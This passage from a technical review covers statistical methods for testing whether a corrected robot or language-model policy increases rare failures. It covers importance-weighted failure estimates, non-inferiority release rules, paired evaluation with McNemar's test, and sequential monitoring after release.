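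One of the robots was a simulated four-legged Go2 on bumpy ground. Its failure rate was estimated from about 120,000 weighted episodes per policy. The estimated rate fell from 3.58 to 2.43 per 10,000 episodes after six rounds, and to 1.47 with a lower threshold that made the specialist act more often. In matched episodes, the correction turned 681 failures into successes but also turned 335 successes into failures. These are raw counts from a test that favoured difficult ground, so they don't show how often either change would occur in normal use.

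On two simulated manipulation benchmarks where failures were counted directly, the specialist on its own failed more often than the policy it was meant to improve, at 2.13% compared with 1.87% on LIBERO and 16.30% compared with 14.40% on RoboTwin. When the old policy handled the low-risk cases, the rates fell to 1.40% and 13.30%. Training on a set full of dangerous situations evidently made the specialist worse at ordinary ones, and a test suite made up of dangerous starts could have missed that decline.

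He and colleagues' results also show what weighting does to a small test. They ran a real robot arm 50 times per policy on a task with a banana and estimated that the failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%. The effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

equals the number of episodes if all weights are the same and shrinks as they become more unequal. Here it was 12.44. This is a rough guide, because uneven weights do no harm if the heavily weighted starts never lead to failure, but a failure rate of a few percent is hard to pin down with so little data.

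Another weakness is that the same predictor chooses the training data, decides which policy acts, and picks the test episodes. If it fails to predict some kind of failure, the specialist gets little training in the situations that cause it, the old policy stays in control there, and the test rarely includes them. The proposals always include some uniform sampling, so the estimate remains unbiased, but on the four-legged robot the uniform share was only 1%. The robot also met new ground at every step, and an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. The reported intervals for the real robot don't account for the predictor's errors. To check a correction independently, the tester should train a separate predictor on separate runs, or include many more ordinary starts.

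### Failures that come from the agent's own randomness

Choosing start states doesn't help much if every start is about equally safe and failure depends on an unlucky sequence of the agent's own random actions. Yang and colleagues address this case for language models, which choose each word at random from a list of probabilities. They hold the prompt fixed and change the model's weights to obtain a second model that produces the failure more often. The second model serves as the proposal. The weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios for all its words,

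$$w(y)=\prod_{\ell}\frac{p(y_\ell\mid y_{<\ell})}{q(y_\ell\mid y_{<\ell})},$$

where p is the original model and q the altered one. The formula would work equally well for a robot policy that draws its actions at random.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in two small language models on more than 300 simple events whose true probabilities, as low as one in a billion, they could work out independently. For events in one group that were rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, after accounting for training the altered model. The estimates are still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

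The altered model starts from the policy under test, so this method doesn't assume that earlier versions failed in the same way. But the tester has to define the failure in advance and supply a signal that guides the search towards it. For an agent that might delete important data, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. If the agent can also destroy the data in a way the signal doesn't cover, such as overwriting a file, the altered model may rarely do so, and the estimate will usually be too low.

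## Comparing the policy before and after the correction

In the running example, a failure rate of 0.5% is alarming because the old policy failed in only 0.05% of episodes. To find out whether a correction made the tail worse, a tester has to estimate the difference between the two policies, and errors in both tests affect that estimate.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show safety

Many developers run both policies and release the new one if the scores don't differ significantly. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes with each policy in the running example and compares the failures with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two proportions. The corrected policy fails ten times as often, but the difference isn't significant in about 72% of such comparisons. With 300 episodes each, the figure is over 99%, so the damaged policy is more likely to pass when the tester runs fewer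 episodes.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, contrast this rule with a stricter one. Let D be the new score minus the old one, $\hat D$ its estimate, σ the standard error, and ε the largest loss that the developer would tolerate. With z = 1.645 for 95% confidence, the two rules release the new model if

$$\hat D+z\sigma\ge-\varepsilon\quad\text{(no detected harm)},\qquad \hat D-z\sigma\ge-\varepsilon\quad\text{(non-inferiority)}.$$

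The first rule blocks a release only if the data show harm, while the second allows a release only if the data rule out harm greater than the tolerance, ε. If the true loss is 0.20, ε is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, the first rule allows release 56% of the time and the second 0.08%.

The gap widened when Zhang and colleagues simulated models with scores on 32 separate groups of inputs, one of which had a loss of 0.022 where 0.02 was allowed. The first rule released the model in 99.7% of trials and an exact version of the second in 2.6%. The first rule's rate was so high partly because it divided its 5% error allowance among the 32 groups, so it blocked a release only when there was very strong evidence of harm in at least one of them. Releasing this model would have done little extra damage because its loss was barely over the limit, but the first rule also gives no protection against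 larger losses when the test is short.

### A non-inferiority test

The stricter rule is called a non-inferiority test, and it comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than the standard one. For a corrected policy, it works as follows:

1. Choose the metric and the margin ε before the test.
2. Run both policies and estimate the difference.
3. Calculate how bad the difference could be at 95% confidence.
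4. Release the corrected policy if even that value is within the margin. Otherwise keep the old one.

Suppose the developer would accept an increase in the failure rate of up to 0.1 percentage points. A test of 1,000 episodes per policy can't show that the increase is within this limit, because even if neither policy fails, the corrected policy's failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. If the correction did no damage and both policies fail in 0.05% of episodes, the developer needs roughly 6,000 to 9,000 episodes per policy for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is within the limit, depending on how the test handles small counts. This is more than the number needed to catch the damage in the running example.

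Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with small networks that classify handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 0.03. Every proposed update failed, including some with higher average accuracy than the old model. With so few examples, their bound allows an error of about 0.41, so hardly any update could have passed.

Keeping the old policy also carries risk, because it still makes the mistake that the correction was meant to remove. If that mistake injures people, a developer may reasonably accept a wider margin for other failures. The developer can also keep the old policy but stop using it in the affected situations while testing continues, as Amazon's engineers did with handwritten rules for Alexa.

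The margin should reflect how much harm is tolerable. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017), a paper on clinical trials, bases the margin on statistical reasoning and clinical judgment. *Operon-S1* (2026), which tests a controller for biomedical agents, instead derives the margin from random variation between runs. With five baseline runs, its margin is 1.25 standard deviations. Such a rule permits a larger loss on a noisier benchmark, even if losses there are just as harmful.

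A variant may also fail the test because there is too little data to tell whether it does harm. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared two versions of a language-model agent on 15 tasks, with a margin of 0.10 set in advance. Four of six variants failed the test only because their confidence intervals were too wide. Two variants of the same configuration changed the reward by −0.133 and +0.133. *Stateful CARS* calls the result unresolved and estimates that settling it would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

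Margins also add up over repeated corrections. If each correction is allowed to raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, the policy after ten corrections may fail in one more episode per hundred than the first policy. The developer can prevent this by comparing every new policy with the same early version.

### Several metrics and several tail levels

A tester who compares the policies at five tail levels has five chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% error rate, an undamaged policy would trigger at least one alarm 23% of the time. The real figure is lower because the levels share many episodes. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five tests, it requires about 49% more episodes to keep the same *power* (the probability of detecting a real difference).

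A release gate that requires the policy to pass every non-inferiority test doesn't need this adjustment for multiple testing. If the policy is worse by more than the margin on some metric, it can be released only if the test of that metric wrongly passes it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, the gate also blocks harmless corrections more often. If a harmless correction has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

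This guarantee no longer holds if the tester picks a tail level after seeing the results, since the result can reverse from one level to another. Searching through many corrected policies causes the same problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates, tested each at the 5% significance level, and released one if any passed. They released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when they divided the 5% by 100.

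A developer who adjusts a failed correction and retests it on the same episodes is conducting such a search, one candidate at a time. The error rate would rise more slowly than in the simulation, where candidates are independent, because successive corrections usually resemble each other. The safe approach is to develop on one set of episodes and test each release attempt on a fresh set.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

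For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the normal approximation gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the true difference between the scores. If the tester runs the policies on separate episodes, $\sigma_D^2=\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+\sigma_{\text{new}}^2$ and n is the number of episodes with each policy. For an average, the σ² of each policy is the variance of a single episode. For CVaR, it is the squared standard error multiplied by the number of episodes, which is about 1,830 for the old policy and 17,140 for the corrected one at the 5% level. The difference is 7.34 points, so n is 7.85 × 18,970/7.34², or about 2,800.

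| Metric | Before | After | Episodes per policy | Conclusion if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2,100 (exact test: 2,200) | Worse |
| 5% CVaR | 88.8 | 81.4 | 2,800 | Worse |
| Mean return | 99.95 | 100.50 | 2,800 | **Better** |
| Mean return with a failure priced at −10,000 | 95.0 | 50.5 | 2,200 | Worse |
| Failure rate from starts in the rare state | 5% | 50% | 12 (exact test: 17) | Worse |

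Estimating the mean return takes as many episodes as estimating the CVaR but leads to the opposite conclusion. The mean did rise after the correction, so a longer test would only make a tester who relies on it more confident in releasing a policy that fails ten times as often.

The normal approximation is unreliable when failures are few. With 12 starts per policy in the rare state, Fisher's exact test has only about 59% power, so the tester should plan for 15 to 20 starts per policy. Calculations that treat the number of failures as random give about 80% power or slightly more for the CVaR and the two means at the listed numbers.

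These comparisons take more episodes than the earlier tests with a fixed limit on failures, which needed only ten starts in the rare state. Those tests assumed the tester already knew both failure rates and only had to decide which policy was which.

Sequential tests can stop as soon as the result is clear, which saves robot time when the difference between the policies is large. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces one for robot policies that either succeed or fail, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to other scores. The tester can't instead repeat an ordinary significance test after every episode, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

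### Paired evaluation

Some episodes are harder than others for any policy. In a paired evaluation, the tester runs both policies from the same start states with the same environment randomness and subtracts the returns episode by episode. The variance of the difference is then

$$\sigma_D^2=\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+\sigma_{\text{new}}^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_{\text{old}},R_{\text{new}}).$$

If the same episodes tend to go well or badly under both policies, the covariance is positive and the tester needs fewer episodes. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured this reduction for 40 pairs of language models that had answered the same questions. The paired test needed fewer questions for every pair, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39 (median 2.15).

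The effect was larger in a hotel-pricing simulator. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, had a language model edit a pricing policy and compared the result with a rule-based benchmark on the same 5,000 episodes. This policy was a table of target prices by time, remaining rooms and market conditions, not a trained network. The edited policy's revenue per available room was 108.47 (95% interval 107.61 to 109.34), compared with 108.75 (107.81 to 109.68) for the benchmark.

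The separate intervals alone would give the gap between the policies an uncertainty range about 2.5 wide. The paired interval, from −0.69 to 0.15, was about a third as wide. Zhu and Chang would have needed around 46,000 episodes per policy to get the same precision without pairing. The paired interval includes zero, but that alone doesn't show that the policies are equivalent. The edited policy would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 but fail one with a margin of 0.5. The comparison also doesn't show what the edit changed, because the benchmark wasn't the pre-edit policy, which earned 102.75.

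The change in CVaR needs a different calculation because it isn't an average of episode-by-episode differences. The tester can draw pairs of episodes at random with replacement, recompute both CVaRs and their difference, and repeat this many times to get an interval. Averaging the worst 5% of the paired differences instead measures how much the correction hurt the episodes it hurt most. If the returns are noisy, that average is below zero even for a harmless correction.

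### Counting flips

When each episode either succeeds or fails, a pair has four possible outcomes. Only two of them help to compare the policies: a *fix*, in which the old policy failed and the new one succeeded, and a *break*, in which the reverse happened. McNemar's test asks whether fixes and breaks are equally likely. If they are, each flip is like a coin toss, and for b breaks and c fixes the exact two-sided p-value is

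$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\Big(\frac12\Big)^{b+c}$$

(or 1, if the formula gives more than 1). *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems, of which a new method fixed eight and broke one. The p-value is 0.039, and the 11 problems on which the methods agreed don't affect it. The exact formula matters when flips are rare. *Lost in the Request* (2026) warns that resampling all the items, a common alternative, overstates the evidence from a few flips in the same direction.

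In the running example, pairing helps little with failures because the old policy fails so rarely that its failures add little noise. In the best case, the corrected policy fails in every episode in which the old one failed, plus another 0.45% of episodes. With no old failures fixed, six new ones are enough for significance, and the tester needs about 1,760 paired episodes for 80% power, compared with 2,200 separate ones.

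Pairing can help much more when comparing mean returns. If the ordinary returns of the two policies have a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs only about 1,300 pairs instead of 2,800 episodes per policy, and so reaches the misleading conclusion sooner.

McNemar's test has a further limitation for corrections, because it compares the number of breaks with the number of fixes and ignores how serious each one is. For Coelho and Solowjow's hammering robot, with 41 fixes and 13 breaks, the p-value is about 0.0002 in favour of the edit. If the 13 broken scenes had been the dangerous ones, the edit could have made the robot less safe despite this result. The tester should therefore count breaks by severity and examine each serious one.

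In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved language-model agents by editing a *skill*, a document of instructions that the agent reads, without changing the model's weights. In one experiment, they added the most promising edit at each step and recorded how many tasks changed from fail to pass and from pass to fail. One step turned 57 failed spreadsheet tasks into passes but also turned 21 passes into failures. Another step fixed 26 tasks but broke 46.

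The edits had been written for other tasks. When Ni and colleagues inspected the flips, they found that most of the fixes were related to the edit, while the breaks usually weren't. Because of the breaks, the overall pass rate stayed below that of their main method, which merged all the edits at once. Some of the flips may be due to chance, since a task could take the agent more than 30 steps and its success varied from run to run.

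To measure chance flips, the tester can run the old policy twice on the same start states. In Abbas and Seraj's repeat runs, 18 of 64 scenes flipped with no change to the policy. The tester should also choose the start states before seeing any outcomes. If the test set contains only episodes in which the old policy failed, a rerun can produce fixes but no breaks.

### Why pairing weakens

Pairing works as long as the two policies produce similar episodes. Once the corrected policy takes a different action, it reaches a different state, and the same gust of wind may push one car off the road while the other is somewhere the gust does no harm. The further the episodes diverge, the less correlated their returns are. Pairing works especially poorly for rare states late in an episode, because one policy may reach them and the other may not.

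Two policies run with the same seed can face different random events if the simulator takes all its random numbers from a single stream, as many do. If one policy's episode uses an extra number, say because it meets another pedestrian, every later event in that episode gets a different number from its counterpart in the other policy's episode. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) studied this problem in a simulation of births and maternal deaths. Runs with matching seeds had clearly correlated results even with a single stream, but the correlation was higher when corresponding events kept the same random numbers.

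*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that if the correlation disappears, a paired evaluation is about as precise as an ordinary one. It is less precise only if the correlation is negative, for example when starts that suit the old policy are bad for the new one. The tester can give the episodes less time to diverge by starting both policies from saved states just before the dangerous moment.

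### Monitoring after release

A released policy produces more episodes than any test, so the developer can continue the comparison after release. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021; first published in 2020) presents an early method for this. The method monitors a fixed agent and raises an alarm when its rewards fall below those in a set of recorded reference episodes.

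The obvious test compares average rewards, but rewards within an episode are correlated, and some steps are much noisier than others. In one task, in which the agent has to keep a pendulum upright, the variances of different steps differed by up to five orders of magnitude. Greenberg and Mannor therefore used the weighted sum

$$s=\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

where X is the list of rewards, Σ is their covariance matrix from the reference episodes, and **1** is a vector of ones. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated steps, this divides each reward by its variance, so quiet steps count more. If rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution, no other test is better at detecting an equal drop at every step.

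The monitor runs many times per episode, so it also needs protection against false alarms:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set and join them into a run in which nothing has changed.
2. Apply the test at every scheduled point and note the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that 5% of these runs would trigger an alarm.

In Greenberg and Mannor's experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. When they raised the penalty for forceful actions, the weighted tests detected the change every time, usually within a few episodes. A comparison of plain averages missed the change on the pendulum task even when they tripled the penalty.

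These experiments changed the environment and kept the policy fixed, and the method detects falls in mean reward, whereas in the running example the mean rises. The corrected policy also has an 86% chance of completing a window of 30 episodes without a failure. A single failed episode might set off an alarm, but it would do so under the old policy too, so the alarm wouldn't show that failures had become more common.

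To detect that, the developer can monitor failures directly with a running score that starts at 1. After each episode, they multiply the score by the probability of the outcome at a failure rate of 0.5% and divide it by the probability at the old rate of 0.05%. A failure multiplies the score by 10, and a success multiplies it by about 0.9955. If the failure rate hasn't changed, the score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the developer watches.

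*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the expected time to an alarm as ln 100 divided by the average growth of the score's logarithm per episode. For the corrected policy, that is about 660 episodes, or nearly three eight-hour shifts. The true average is somewhat longer because the score overshoots 100. The agent will have failed three or four times by the time the alarm sounds, so the monitor limits the damage but can't replace a test before release.

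The score depends on a good guess of the new failure rate. If the correction had only doubled the rate to 0.1%, the successes would pull the score down faster than the failures raised it, and there would probably be no alarm. A score designed for 0.1% would take about 24,000 episodes to detect the increase.

Simpler monitors can raise many more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested several on streams of scores for language-model answers. A standard significance test, repeated after every observation without adjustment, raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 75% in another, compared with 3% for a running score of the kind described above.
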